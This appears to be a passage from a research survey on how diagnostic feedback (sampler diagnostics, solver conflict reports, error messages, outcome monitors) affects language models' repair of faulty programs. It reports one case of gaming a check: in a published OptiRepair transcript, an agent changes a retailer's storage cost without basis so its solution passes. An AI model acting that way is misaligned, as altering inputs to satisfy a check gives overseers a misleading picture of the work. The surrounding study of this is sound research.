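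Other experiments give better evidence that noticing a fault and recovering from it are separate steps. In ToolMaze, agents received an error message for every explicit fault, whether transient or permanent, yet they recovered from 81% of the transient ones and 38% of the permanent ones. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under complex constraints, gave models detailed feedback on their errors. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors, the highest rate of any model tested, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%.

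In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, the difference between reporting a failure and fixing it was clearest for file-permission faults. Agents reported these faults honestly in 78% of runs but reached the correct answer in only 7%. The sandbox normally stopped them from changing the permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 10% to 82%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4%. The error message was the same throughout, so its usefulness depended on whether the agent was allowed and able to apply the fix.

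## Experiments with statistical diagnostics in model repair

A statistical model can run without an error and still describe its data badly. Statisticians have developed detailed diagnostics for such failures, and in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models repair programs better when they can read these diagnostics. They gave fifteen language models the same faulty probabilistic programs, which are statistical models written as code, and varied the feedback. Of the published experiments on repair, theirs comes closest to testing language models with and without solver diagnostics.

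### What a sampler does and how it can fail

Suppose a shop wants to estimate its average number of customers per hour from a month of counts. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each average is before anyone looks at the data, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of the counts for each possible average. Together they determine the posterior, which describes how plausible each average is given the data. Most realistic programs have no formula for the posterior, so a sampler draws a few thousand values from it. It draws them as a chain, stepping from one value to the next so that more plausible values turn up more often.

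A single chain can get stuck, so statisticians run several and compare them using R-hat. R-hat is roughly the spread of all the draws together divided by the spread within a single chain, and is close to 1 when the chains agree. If one chain stays around 2 and another around 5, each with a standard deviation of 1, R-hat is about 2. Xu and colleagues required a value below 1.05.

The sampler finds each new value by simulating a ball rolling over a surface shaped by the posterior. A transition is divergent when the simulated path strays far from the true one, usually because the surface curves too sharply for the step size. The limit was 15 divergent transitions.

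Like a convergence flag, R-hat and divergences concern the computation, not whether the program suits the data. A posterior predictive check tests the program by generating many artificial datasets from the fitted program and comparing them with the real one. The comparison here uses the mean, standard deviation, maximum and number of zeros. For example, the program would fail if the shop had 40 hours without a customer and fewer than 1% of the artificial datasets had that many.

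Held-out predictive density is the average log probability that a program assigns to data left out of the fitting. A program passed if its score was at most 0.15 below that of a known correct program, so it assigned that data, on average, at least 86% as much probability as the correct program did.

### Three kinds of feedback on the same faulty programs

The repair experiment used eight bugs. Four are visible in the code, such as a noise level fixed at a tiny value, and almost all the language models repaired these whatever the feedback, so the comparison depends on the other four. Xu and colleagues class those as invisible in the code, because the program is a standard implementation of its description and the fault can be detected only from the data. Three use the wrong distribution: a normal for data with outliers, a Poisson for counts that vary too much for it, and a Poisson for counts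 with too many zeros. The fourth, the hierarchical funnel, is a formulation that the sampler can't explore properly.

In each round, the harness ran the program and applied the checks. If the program failed any, the language model received the task description, the program and one of three messages, and could revise the program up to three times. The no-feedback message said only that the program might be misspecified and asked for a corrected version. The unit-test message reported whether the program compiled, ran and returned finite numbers of the right shape, which the faulty programs always did. The diagnostic message gave the results of the statistical checks with a plain-language explanation, for example that the spread of the data lay in the extreme tail of the program's predictions. It didn't name the distribution to use instead.

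In all three conditions, the harness used the diagnostics to decide whether to ask for another revision. The comparison therefore measures what a language model gains from reading the diagnostics when the harness already acts on them. The table shows how often each model repaired the invisible bugs.

| Language model | Diagnostics | No feedback | Unit-test verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92% | 33% | 33% |
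| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 75% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 75% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 58% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 58% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 75% | 67% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67% | 67% | 58% |
| Phi-4 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
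| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 67% | 83% | 50% |

Most of these figures come from only 12 runs, three for each bug, though Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 had 24. With 12 runs, a single run changes a figure by about 8 percentage points, so only large differences mean much for any one model. GPT-5.1's rise from 4 repairs to 11 is large enough to count, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 7 to 10 could easily be chance.

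Xu and colleagues therefore base their conclusions on all the runs together, matched by language model, bug and random seed. Across 228 matched runs, the repair rate was 46% with diagnostics, 36% with no feedback and 27% with the unit-test verdict. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs with different outcomes. In 42 pairs the repair succeeded only with diagnostics, and in 19 only without feedback. If diagnostics and no feedback worked equally well, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. The evidence that the unit-test verdict did harm is about as strong, with 29 pairs repaired only without feedback and 10 only with the verdict. But the test treats the pairs as independent, although they all involve the same four bugs, so the results might differ with other bugs.

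### Why "all checks pass" made repair less likely

Every program that runs passes the unit tests, so passing doesn't show whether a program suits the data. Xu and colleagues conclude that the language models nevertheless treated a pass as evidence that nothing was wrong, and so left the fault in place. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 9 of 12 programs with no feedback, but only 3 when told that all checks had passed. Both Gemini 2.5 models, however, did better with this feedback than without it.

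The wording of the no-feedback message may explain part of the difference. It implies that the program is faulty, which is a useful hint when that is true. Testing a message that only asks for another version would show how much of the difference comes from the false report that the program has no problems and how much from the missing hint.

A convergence flag can also be falsely reassuring, because a solver can converge to a solution of the wrong problem. Xu and colleagues didn't test a bare "converged" message, but their result suggests that it could discourage an agent from checking further.

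False alarms can do harm too. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports that Mao and colleagues found that, across six kinds of task, agents damaged correct work when told it was faulty. The repair loop in *Calibration, Not Compilation* can't measure this harm, because it starts from faulty programs and stops as soon as a program passes.

### Which language models gained

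The benefit was largest for models that were capable but didn't repair most bugs unaided. Very weak models gained little because they couldn't turn a correct diagnosis into a better program. A model told that the data vary more than its program allows has to know, for example, that a negative binomial distribution allows more variation than a Poisson. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B repaired nothing in any condition.

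GPT-5.5, by contrast, repaired 83% of the programs both with diagnostics and with no feedback. A strong model can do this because there are few standard fixes. If it suspects any fault, it can replace a normal distribution with one that tolerates outliers, or a Poisson with a negative binomial, without knowing which check failed.

This explanation doesn't fit every model. GPT-4.1 repaired 67% with no feedback, twice GPT-5.1's rate. Diagnostics didn't help GPT-4.1, even though it still had room to improve. DeepSeek-V4-flash did worse with diagnostics, but only by two runs.

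### The funnel bug and convergence diagnostics

The hierarchical funnel is the only one of the four bugs that R-hat and divergences themselves reveal. It can occur in a program that estimates the average test score at each of several schools, along with the spread between schools. The averages can differ widely when the spread is large but must be nearly equal when it is near zero, so the posterior narrows like a funnel, and a step size that suits the wide part is too large for the narrow part. The usual repair is to write each school's average as the overall mean plus the spread times a standardized offset, which describes the same distribution in a form that the sampler can explore. In the faulty version, R-hat was 1.15 and there were 104 divergences, both well beyond their limits.

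Xu and colleagues don't report a separate repair rate for this bug, but we can infer some of the results from the totals. With diagnostics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired everything, including the funnel in all three runs each. GPT-5.1 failed only once, so it repaired the funnel at least twice. But these models may have done just as well on the funnel without diagnostics. GPT-5.1's four repairs with no feedback could include all three funnel runs, in which case its whole gain came from repairing the wrong distributions.

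Convergence diagnostics also detected few faulty programs. In a larger test with 200 faulty programs and 14 kinds of bug, R-hat and divergences alone flagged 6% of the programs, while posterior predictive checks flagged 56% and held-out density flagged 59%. The experiment is therefore good evidence about diagnostics that compare a program with data, but weak evidence about those that monitor the computation.

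The case study *AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026) shows that an agent can act on R-hat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote and improved probabilistic programs while reading R-hat, divergences and a held-out score. In one run, the agent modelled ordinary noise and outliers with two separate distributions. The chains sometimes swapped the roles of the two, and R-hat rose to 1.52. The agent then solved the problem by fixing the width of the outlier distribution at a value based on the data. In another run, it rejected two variants with 15 and 282 divergences. But the agent could also see the held-out score, and Dürr did not test the agent without the sampler diagnostics, so it might have made the same choices without them.

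### The grader and the correct program

In the repair experiment, Xu and colleagues used the same checks, with the same fixed thresholds, to produce feedback, stop the loop and judge success. A language model told which check failed could in principle pass that check without correcting the program. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a program can pass a predictive check because its predictions are so wide that almost any data would fit them.

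A second experiment reduces this problem. Nine language models wrote programs from scratch, and among the programs that ran, the share with a statistical fault ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47% for GPT-4o-mini. The models then tried to repair the faulty programs. Success depended only on how the repaired program's held-out density compared with that of a known correct program. The grading still isn't fully independent of the feedback, because held-out density is also one of the checks used to produce it. The pooled results for seven of the models, on 98 faulty programs, include some stronger alternatives to diagnostics.

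| Feedback | Repaired |
|---|---|
| Diagnostics | 84% |
| Review by another language model | 71% |
| General checklist for Bayesian analysis | 63% |
| No feedback | 46% |
| Unit-test verdict with summary statistics of the data | 46% |
| Unit-test verdict alone | 36% |

The checklist contained nothing specific to the program, yet it improved on no feedback by nearly half as much as diagnostics did. Much of the benefit of diagnostics in the first experiment may also have come simply from prompting the model to check for statistical faults. But diagnostics did better than the checklist and the review, and both differences were statistically significant, so specific evidence about the fault helped as well.

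The pooled figures exclude the weakest models, on the grounds that they couldn't act on any feedback. This hides a possible harm from diagnostics, since GPT-4o-mini repaired 41% of its faulty programs with no feedback but only 18% with diagnostics.

Both experiments also rely on a known correct program, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. With that program, the checks detected 88% of the 200 faulty programs. A version that didn't need it detected 62%, and adding an automated search through a small library of standard models raised that to 78%. False alarms stayed at 2%. Xu and colleagues don't report repair results for these versions, so it is unknown how much of the benefit would remain.

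It is also unclear how much the plain-language reading helped beyond the raw numbers. In a small comparison, replacing the numbers with the reading raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's repair rate from 33% to 50%, which would be two more repairs in 12 runs, while the 7B version stayed at 0%. However, 33% is also the larger model's rate in the main results, where the diagnostic message supposedly included the reading, so it is unclear which version of the message the other models received. Either version gives much more information than a status flag, since a simple rule could identify the type of bug from the failed checks in 61% of detected cases.

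### Diagnostics that the harness uses without showing them

A harness can also use diagnostics without showing the results to the language model. *RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) did this with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its software runs each program and applies seven checks, including an R-hat of at most 1.05, no divergences, and an effective sample size of at least 400. (Effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would carry as much information as the chain.) If a program passes fewer than five checks, the software discards its likelihood and has the model write a new one. After two such replacements, it replaces the prior instead.

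Kanda and colleagues compared RefineStat with the best of five unaided attempts by Llama-3-8B, using data on deaths after infant heart surgery. The unaided programs averaged more than 1,000 divergences, while RefineStat's had none. But RefineStat also rejects invalid code while the model is writing it. The ablation removed only these checks, so it doesn't show how much the diagnostics contributed.

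Starting again without feedback can work as well as retrying with it. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested code models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 model-problem pairs, in each of which the model had already failed the programming problem eight times. Fresh attempts without feedback solved 26 of the 290. Attempts that included the failed code and facts from its test run also solved 26, while those that included the failed code with generic bullet points solved 11, and those with the failed code alone solved 8. The facts helped, but only enough to offset the harm of showing the model its failed code. *Calibration, Not Compilation* has no condition in which the language model starts afresh, so its results don't rule out that fresh attempts would have worked as well as diagnostics. Larger models may well make better use of feedback than those İşcan tested.

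In *AI4BayesCode*, Zou, Jiang and Chen (2026) gave diagnostics to a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote samplers from descriptions of statistical models. Their system reviews the code for more than twenty common mistakes, then runs the sampler and checks R-hat, effective sample size and the posterior predictions. If the sampler fails, the system returns the results to Claude, which revises the code, with a limit of five attempts. In one experiment, all 80 samplers passed. When Zou and colleagues applied the review and runtime checks only after Claude had finished writing, 43 of 80 samplers passed the review, and 28 of those also passed the runtime checks.

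The 15 samplers that passed the review and then failed show that running the code reveals mistakes that reading it misses. The rise from 28 to 80 is harder to interpret, because the full system also allowed retries and stopped once a sampler passed the same checks that defined success. Zou and colleagues removed the code review and the runtime checks together, so the effect of R-hat alone is unknown. As a more independent measure of quality, they compared chains from the finished samplers with chains from trusted implementations, and R-hat was below 1.01 for most of the 16 statistical models. The code review also includes a check for the funnel, so a reviewer who knows to look for this supposedly invisible bug can find it without running the program.

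Newer language models need less of this help. Given only the description and a requirement that the code compile, Opus 4.7 wrote samplers with an R-hat of 1.01 or more for 23 of the benchmark's statistical models, compared with 7 for Opus 5.

Even so, a strong recent model can benefit from seeing diagnostics that the harness already uses. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, by Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 proposes equations for an unknown system, and a numerical engine fits them, keeps the best-supported ones and chooses the next experiment. The engine can show Claude how strongly the data support each equation and where its predictions miss the data. Yuh and colleagues tested all four combinations of showing or hiding these two kinds of information, with the engine running throughout. On both benchmarks in this test, the final prediction error was lowest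 when Claude saw both kinds and highest when it saw neither. They measured this error against the true system, not by the feedback Claude saw. However, the feedback described how well each equation fitted the data, not whether the fitting procedure had converged.

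## Experiments with optimization-solver status and conflict reports

When an optimization solver finds that a problem has no solution, it can list the conflicting constraints. This is more specific than a convergence flag or a high R-hat, so an agent should find it easier to act on. In the experiments below, some language models given such reports repaired almost every faulty problem, and others repaired very few. None of the experiments compared agents that saw the report with agents that didn't.

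### Which constraints conflict

An optimization problem asks for values of some variables that minimize or maximize an objective, such as cost, while satisfying a set of constraints.

Suppose a factory can make at most 100 units a week. Its plan requires at least 60 units of product A, at most 80 units of A, and at least 50 units of product B. The two minimums add up to 110, which is more than the factory can make, so the plan is infeasible. An irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS) is a set of constraints that cannot all hold, but could if any one were removed. Here it consists of the limit of 100 and the two minimums. The limit of 80 units of A isn't part of it, because the other three constraints conflict without it.

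In a problem with hundreds of constraints, an IIS narrows the search. If removing one faulty constraint would make the problem feasible, that constraint belongs to every IIS, because any conflict that didn't include it would remain after it was removed. But the IIS doesn't show which of its constraints is faulty. The agent could lower the minimum for B to 40, lower the minimum for A to 50, or raise the factory's limit to 110, and the solver would accept any of these. Only the description of the factory can show which number is wrong. A problem can also contain several separate conflicts, so the solver may still report "infeasible" after a correct repair.

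### The same report in different hands

*OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) tested how well language models use solver status and conflict reports on 284 faulty supply-chain problems. Each problem covers a chain of two to five stages, from factory to retailer, and typically has 60 to 350 constraints. A program had inserted one error into each problem, such as a capacity far below demand or a missing delivery.

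At every step, the agent saw the problem description, the solver status, the IIS and its own recent actions. It could ask the solver for more detail, or relax, delete or change a constraint. Gurobi, a commercial solver, then solved the problem again. The agent had up to 20 steps to make the problem feasible. Software then checked whether the solution made sense as a supply-chain policy, for example whether stock levels were reasonably stable and the costs matched the description. If a check failed, the agent received an explanation and could try again, up to three times.

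| | Restored feasibility | Also passed the supply-chain checks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 general models | 27.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.5% | 42.2% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 97.2% | 81.7% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 80.3% |

The 27.6% figure probably overstates how often the general models repaired infeasible problems. In 30 of the 284 problems, the inserted error distorted the costs but left the problem feasible. If all 30 count as restored, the general models repaired only about 19% of the initially infeasible problems, while the trained models still repaired about 97%.

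General and trained models received the same information, so the gap comes from how they used it. Besides reading an IIS correctly, the agent has to trace a conflict back through the supply chain, choose a change of the right size, and avoid repeating a failed repair. GPT-5.2 solved 73% of the problems in which the IIS pointed to a single impossible inventory constraint, but only 7% of those with overstated demand, where the conflict spread over many constraints. The trained Qwen model solved 97% of the first type and 85% of the second.

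Some of the trained models' skill comes from familiarity with the benchmark. The program that generated the benchmark's problems also generated their training problems, with the same ten types of error. In a published transcript, the trained Qwen model calls the fault "an ME-4 error", the benchmark's own code for a capacity set too low. The training also rewarded the models for targeting constraints in the IIS and penalized them for changing constraints outside it. The results show that a small model can learn to use conflict reports very well on familiar faults, but they don't show how well it would do on faults that its training didn't cover.

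Adding supply-chain knowledge to the general models' prompts did not replace training. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's overall success rate from 30% to 38% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 42% to 18%.

Ao and colleagues always gave the agents the solver status and the IIS, so their results can't show how many problems the agents would have repaired without this information. A general model that restores feasibility in a quarter of cases may be getting a lot of help from the IIS or almost none.

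About one in four of the general models' feasible repairs failed the supply-chain checks. That average includes three models that failed mostly because they didn't follow the required answer format, and among the other 19 the rate was about one in eight. Passing the checks doesn't guarantee that a repair is sound. In the published transcript, the inserted error was a capacity set too low, and the agent correctly raised it. The solution then failed a check because the retailer, where storage costs $8 per unit, held more stock than the warehouse, where it costs $3. The agent changed the retailer's cost to $3 and the solution passed, although nothing in the exchange suggests $8 was wrong.

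### Feasible again, but not necessarily right

*ORLoopBench* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026), a companion study by the same researchers, tested 26 language models on 450 infeasible problems, again giving them the IIS. The problems were smaller, with about ten constraints on average. The study expanded *Solver-in-the-Loop*, which appeared in January 2026. Most models eventually restored feasibility in more than 90% of cases. A stricter score counted only repairs that took at most five steps and kept the objective value within 5% of the original. On this score, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 82% of cases and a specially trained 8-billion-parameter model in 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer general model, reached 92% without special training, so the large gap in *OptiRepair* may partly reflect the age of the models and the size of the problems.

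Ao and colleagues also measured diagnostic accuracy, the share of constraints in the true conflict that the agent named. GPT-5.2 scored 41% and the trained model 62%. The researchers interpret a high repair rate with low diagnostic accuracy as a sign of lucky repairs. But the measure is a poor guide to whether an agent understands the error. In the factory example, an agent that correctly named the minimum for B as the only fault would score 33%, because the conflict contains three constraints. An agent that copied the whole IIS from its prompt would score 100%.

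In some of the problems, the interface also removes part of the diagnostic. In one type, a variable x has a lower bound of 80, while a constraint requires x + y to be at most 50. Gurobi's full report includes conflicting bounds, but the benchmark lists only the names of constraints, so the agent sees the limit of 50 but not the faulty bound. The models still repaired 82% of these problems on average within five steps. They could find the bound in the code or query the solver for it, which suggests that an incomplete report does less harm when the agent can investigate.

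One side test comes close to withholding solver feedback. According to the study, GPT-5.2 reasoned step by step in this test without revising its plan after each solver response. It repaired only 38.5% of 200 problems, less than half its rate in the main test. But the study's prompt templates all include the initial IIS, so the test would at most show the value of updated reports. The description of the test is also hard to reconcile with the results table, which records an average of 6.8 steps per problem.

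In a separate side test, the models rewrote the entire code for problems with whole-number variables instead of changing one constraint at a time. GPT-5.4's code reached the status "optimal" in 90% of cases but matched the intended objective in only 28%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 85% and 22%. The "optimal" status often wrongly suggested that the code was correct, as passed unit tests did in the experiments on statistical programs.

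### Checks for programs that already run

A solver can't report an error when a program runs correctly but describes the wrong problem. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa et al., 2026) studied this case in logical reasoning, constraint problems such as scheduling, and planning. A language model translated each problem from English into a formal language, and a solver then solved the translated problem. Of the incorrect translations by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, 88% still ran in logical reasoning, 39% in constraint problems and 100% in planning.

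Their repair system, DRAGO, looks for such errors with fixed rules that need neither a reference solution nor another language model. Some rules check the program's form, for example whether it uses only the permitted vocabulary. Others run more solver queries. For logic problems, DRAGO checks whether the premises contradict each other and whether they prove or disprove the conclusion. If a constraint problem has no solution, DRAGO removes groups of constraints to find which removal makes the problem solvable. The remaining rules compare the program with the English text. For example, a planning program with four blocks fails the check if the text mentions five.

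A bus-scheduling problem shows what such a test can add to a solver status. The program required drivers to cover work items 1 to 24, but the data contained no item 24. The solver reported that the problem was unsatisfiable at item 24, which showed where the failure appeared but not what to change. When the language model reviewed its own program, it attributed the failure to a harmless zero in the data, and its rewrite was still unsatisfiable. DRAGO found that the problem became solvable without the coverage requirement, and reported this along with the range of item numbers in the data. The model then restricted the requirement to items that the drivers could cover, and the solver found a correct schedule.

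DRAGO keeps a rewrite only if the new program runs and has fewer serious findings than the old one. The rewrite also must not pass by weakening the problem, for instance by dropping one of a plan's goals. If a rewrite fails any of these conditions, DRAGO restores the previous version.

Vaccarino and colleagues tested four language models on five benchmarks, with one round of repair. On average, DRAGO raised accuracy by 12.9 percentage points over no repair and by 8.7 points over having the model review its own program. DRAGO and self-review differed most in how often they broke programs that were correct at first, which was 1.3% of the time for DRAGO and 11.8% for self-review. These rates appear to cover only logic and planning problems, because the saved records for constraint problems don't show which of the first programs were correct.

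The checks can miss an omission that leaves the program runnable. In one logic problem, there are six types of wild turkey, and Tom is a wild turkey but not one of the first five types, so he must belong to the sixth. The program included the rule that each type is a wild turkey but omitted the rule that every wild turkey belongs to one of the six types. The solver correctly returned that Tom's type was undetermined under this program, and no check detected the omission.

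Watching how a program behaves can expose some errors of this kind. *OptiLoop* (Xu, Wang and Dinh, 2026) does this for programs that represent one party in a negotiation, such as a company that has to agree on a supply plan without revealing its costs. The system runs the program against a trusted counterpart and checks, among other things, whether the program's orders move in the right direction when the coordinator changes the price. It also searches the code for cost data that the program never uses. Depending on the evidence, it accepts the program, makes a small correction to the code, or has the language model revise the mathematical formulation, but it never accepts a program when there is serious evidence of an error.

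On 40 test scenarios, the share of programs with the right objective value rose from 66% with ordinary local checks to 93% with the full system. The full system adds both new evidence and new ways of repairing the program, so this comparison can't show how much the language model gained from reading the evidence.

### Better feedback or a stricter acceptance rule

Vaccarino and colleagues ran ablations of DRAGO to separate the effect of the feedback's source from the effect of the rule that accepts or rejects a rewrite. They added the rule to self-review, removed it from DRAGO, and tested a version that repaired only programs with ordinary solver errors. The table shows their results averaged over the four language models and the benchmarks in each area.

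| Repair method | Logic | Constraint problems | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 74.5% | 31.7% | 53.5% |
| Solver errors only | 75.0% | 42.4% | 53.7% |
| Self-review, all rewrites kept | 74.3% | 44.9% | 49.4% |
| Self-review with acceptance rule | 73.5% | 47.2% | 51.9% |
| DRAGO's checks, all rewrites kept | 77.4% | 51.9% | 55.6% |
| DRAGO's checks with acceptance rule | 82.5% | 53.7% | 56.5% |

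Ordinary error messages helped considerably with constraint problems, where many programs failed to run, and hardly at all elsewhere. The source of the feedback mattered more than the acceptance rule. With the rule in place, DRAGO's checks scored 7.1 points higher than self-review on average, and higher in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Adding the rule to self-review gained only 1.1 points, because the rule filters the repairs a model proposes but can't supply better ones.

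The rule helped most in logic, where it added 5.1 points to DRAGO's accuracy. One reason is that the checks raise many false alarms. In the logic tests with the two Claude models, they flagged 95% of the wrong programs but also 43% of the correct ones. The rule then rejected 95% of the rewrites that would have turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Self-review was even less selective and flagged 91% of the correct programs. An agent acting on its own has no such rule to reject bad rewrites, so a tool that simply showed it diagnostics with DRAGO's false-alarm rate could do much more damage.

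In logic, the rule also adds a check to the count of findings. If a rewrite changes the answer from "undetermined" to "true", DRAGO normally has the language model translate the problem again from scratch, and keeps the rewrite only if the new translation also gives "true". Some of the rule's benefit may therefore come from this check.

The comparison between DRAGO's checks and self-review doesn't isolate the effect of reading a diagnosis either. The checks determine both which programs the model rewrites and what it reads about them, and self-review led the model to rewrite far more programs that were already correct. In some logic problems, DRAGO makes the correction without calling the language model, by changing an "or" into an "either but not both". A cleaner test would use the same checks to select the programs, then give the model either the full finding or only a request to try again,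 as *Calibration, Not Compilation* did for statistical programs.

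## Which parts of a diagnostic message help

*Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) compared repairs with and without a diagnosis on 40 faulty optimization programs written by language models, keeping the detected errors and the maximum number of attempts the same. Repairs based on the evidence for each error fixed 11 programs, while generic repairs without that evidence fixed 3. The evidence also restricted what the repair could change, so the restriction may explain part of the gain.

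A diagnostic message can include where the failure occurred, what the tool observed, what it expected, and what the agent could do instead. A few experiments vary these parts separately, though none uses a numerical solver. In the two most detailed experiments, agents gained most from being told what they could do instead.

### Four messages for one failed command

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested two small models on 50 text adventure games, each with three rooms, four objects and a two-step quest. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the harness ran it from the start of the game. If the plan failed, the model received feedback and could submit a new one, up to a total of four attempts.

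In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The harness calls this command 1 because it counts from zero. The table shows the four possible messages in shortened form, with the number of games each model solved.

| Feedback | Message in this game | Qwen-14B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
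| Location and observed value | Label: invalid action; location: command 1; observed: open chest | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Valid alternatives, in prose | Command 1 was rejected; observed "open chest", expected one of "close chest", …, "take spork from chest" | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Valid alternatives, in named fields | Label, location and observed value as above; expected: close chest, …, take spork from chest | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

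The list of alternatives contained up to 12 commands that the game would accept at that point. In this game, it included the command for taking the spork out of the chest. The model used that command in its next plan and won.

The pattern is clearer without the games won on the first plan, which needed no feedback. In the remaining games, Qwen won 6 of 42 with the raw error, 7 of 39 with the location and observed value, and 26 of 41 with the alternatives in prose. Llama won 2 of 44, 1 of 42 and 23 of 44 under the same three conditions. The location and observed value therefore added almost nothing to the raw error.

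The second message mostly repeated information the model already had, so this result doesn't show that locating an error is useless. The raw error gave the number of the failed command, and every retry prompt included the rejected plan. An optimization solver that picks out three conflicting constraints from 350 gives an agent much more new information.

The alternatives mainly helped the models write commands that the game would accept. With the raw error, 35 of Qwen's 50 games ended on an invalid command, compared with 2 when it saw the alternatives in prose. For Llama, the number fell from 41 to 4. But Qwen still lost 15 games with the alternatives, and in 13 of them its last plan was valid. An optimization problem can likewise become feasible again and still be incorrect.

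The format of the message made little difference. With named fields instead of prose, Qwen solved one more game and Llama solved the same number, although both models needed slightly fewer attempts.

Extra attempts also helped little without new information. On a subset of 15 games, with raw error messages, Qwen won 4 and Llama won 2 whether the limit was four attempts or eight. When the messages gave the alternatives in named fields, raising the limit from four to eight increased Qwen's wins from 11 to 12 and Llama's from 9 to 11.

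Ray and Goyal also tried 15 programming tasks in which the harness ran one visible test and kept the rest hidden. Qwen's first answer passed the visible test every time, so the harness never sent any feedback, even though one answer failed a hidden test. A better message can't help if the check misses the error, as when a solver converges on a mistyped equation.

### Notices based on rules from clean runs

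A game engine can list every valid command, but most tools can't detect when a plausible result is wrong. *Outcome Monitors*, by Panthi and Abdelfattah, addresses this with software that learns what normal results look like from the results tools returned in 400 clean ToolMaze tasks. The software keeps any pattern that held every time and had enough examples.

For instance, if a price appeared in at least three results and was always above zero, the software adopts the rule that it must be positive. Other rules require a returned flight number to match the one in the request, a currency to be one of the values seen before, or a subtotal to keep its usual linear relation to another number. To keep the test fair, the rules applied to a task never came from that task's own clean run. The software found 15,041 rules in under two seconds without calling a language model. In an audit on the harder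 tasks, the rules flagged 80% of silent faults and 1.4% of correct results. They can't flag a number that is wrong but plausible, such as an incorrect count.

When a result breaks a rule, the harness passes it to the agent unchanged and attaches a notice. The notice lists the tool, the field, the expected and observed values, and recovery options. In one case, a weather tool returned a temperature as text when the rule required a whole number. The notice offered two options, calling the same tool again or using a different weather tool. The options come from the benchmark's public list of substitute tools, not from the solution to the task. The agent can follow the notice, ignore it or do something else.

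Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the notices on 80 hard ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, using two DeepSeek V4 and two Qwen 3.7 models. Agents completed the task in 90 of 320 runs (28.1%) with the notices, compared with 35 of 320 (10.9%) without them. The system prompt warned about unexpected tool results in both conditions, so that general warning can't explain the gain. After a notice, agents switched to a listed substitute in 49% of cases, called some other tool in 34%, and retried the same tool in 14%.

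On clean tasks, two models completed 74 of 114 runs with the monitor and the same number without it. With the monitor, agents completed five tasks they had otherwise failed and failed five they had otherwise completed. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, since a clean task has no fault for a notice to fix. But the monitor also raised 16 false alarms, and an agent that believes one may abandon a good result.

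### Removing the recovery options

In a further experiment, Panthi and Abdelfattah tested whether the gain depends on the recovery options. They ran two models on 57 new tasks under three conditions. Two of the conditions added a fixed warning to every tool result, saying that the result might be unreliable. One of these also listed recovery options, and the other did not.

| Added to every tool result | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Total |
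|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 of 57 | 12 of 57 | 29 of 114 |
| Warning | 14 of 57 | 16 of 57 | 30 of 114 |
| Warning and recovery options | 19 of 57 | 24 of 57 | 43 of 114 |

The warning had no measurable effect without the options. Restoring them raised completion by 11.4 percentage points (95% interval 2.6 to 20.2).

The bare warning, unsurprisingly, failed. It came with good and bad results alike, so it didn't help the agent find the bad ones. The list of options gave the agent new information, because the tools' descriptions didn't mention substitutes. The experiment therefore shows that it helps to know which tool can replace another, but not how well a warning attached only to suspicious results would work without the list.

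Another comparison tested whether naming the broken rule helps. This time the notice appeared only when a result broke a rule, and it always listed recovery options. One version named the rule, while the other just advised the agent to verify the result. Agents completed 40 of 114 runs with the specific notice and 43 with the general one. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 18 percentage points, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as the 11.4 points that the recovery options added.

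The detailed diagnosis could also add little, because the general notice already marked the suspicious result and listed the tools to try next. A fairer test of the diagnosis would leave out this list, but no experiment in *Outcome Monitors* did so on ToolMaze.

Two other results suggest that a list of substitutes isn't always necessary. One comes from a test of a simpler detector, based only on the published formats of the tools' results. Only 12% of its notices offered more than one recovery option, compared with 92% for the mined rules. The simpler detector still raised the number of tasks one model completed from 13 to 21 of 80, while the mined rules raised it to 25. The rise from 13 to 21 could be chance, but half of the tasks had a transient fault, for which a retry is enough.

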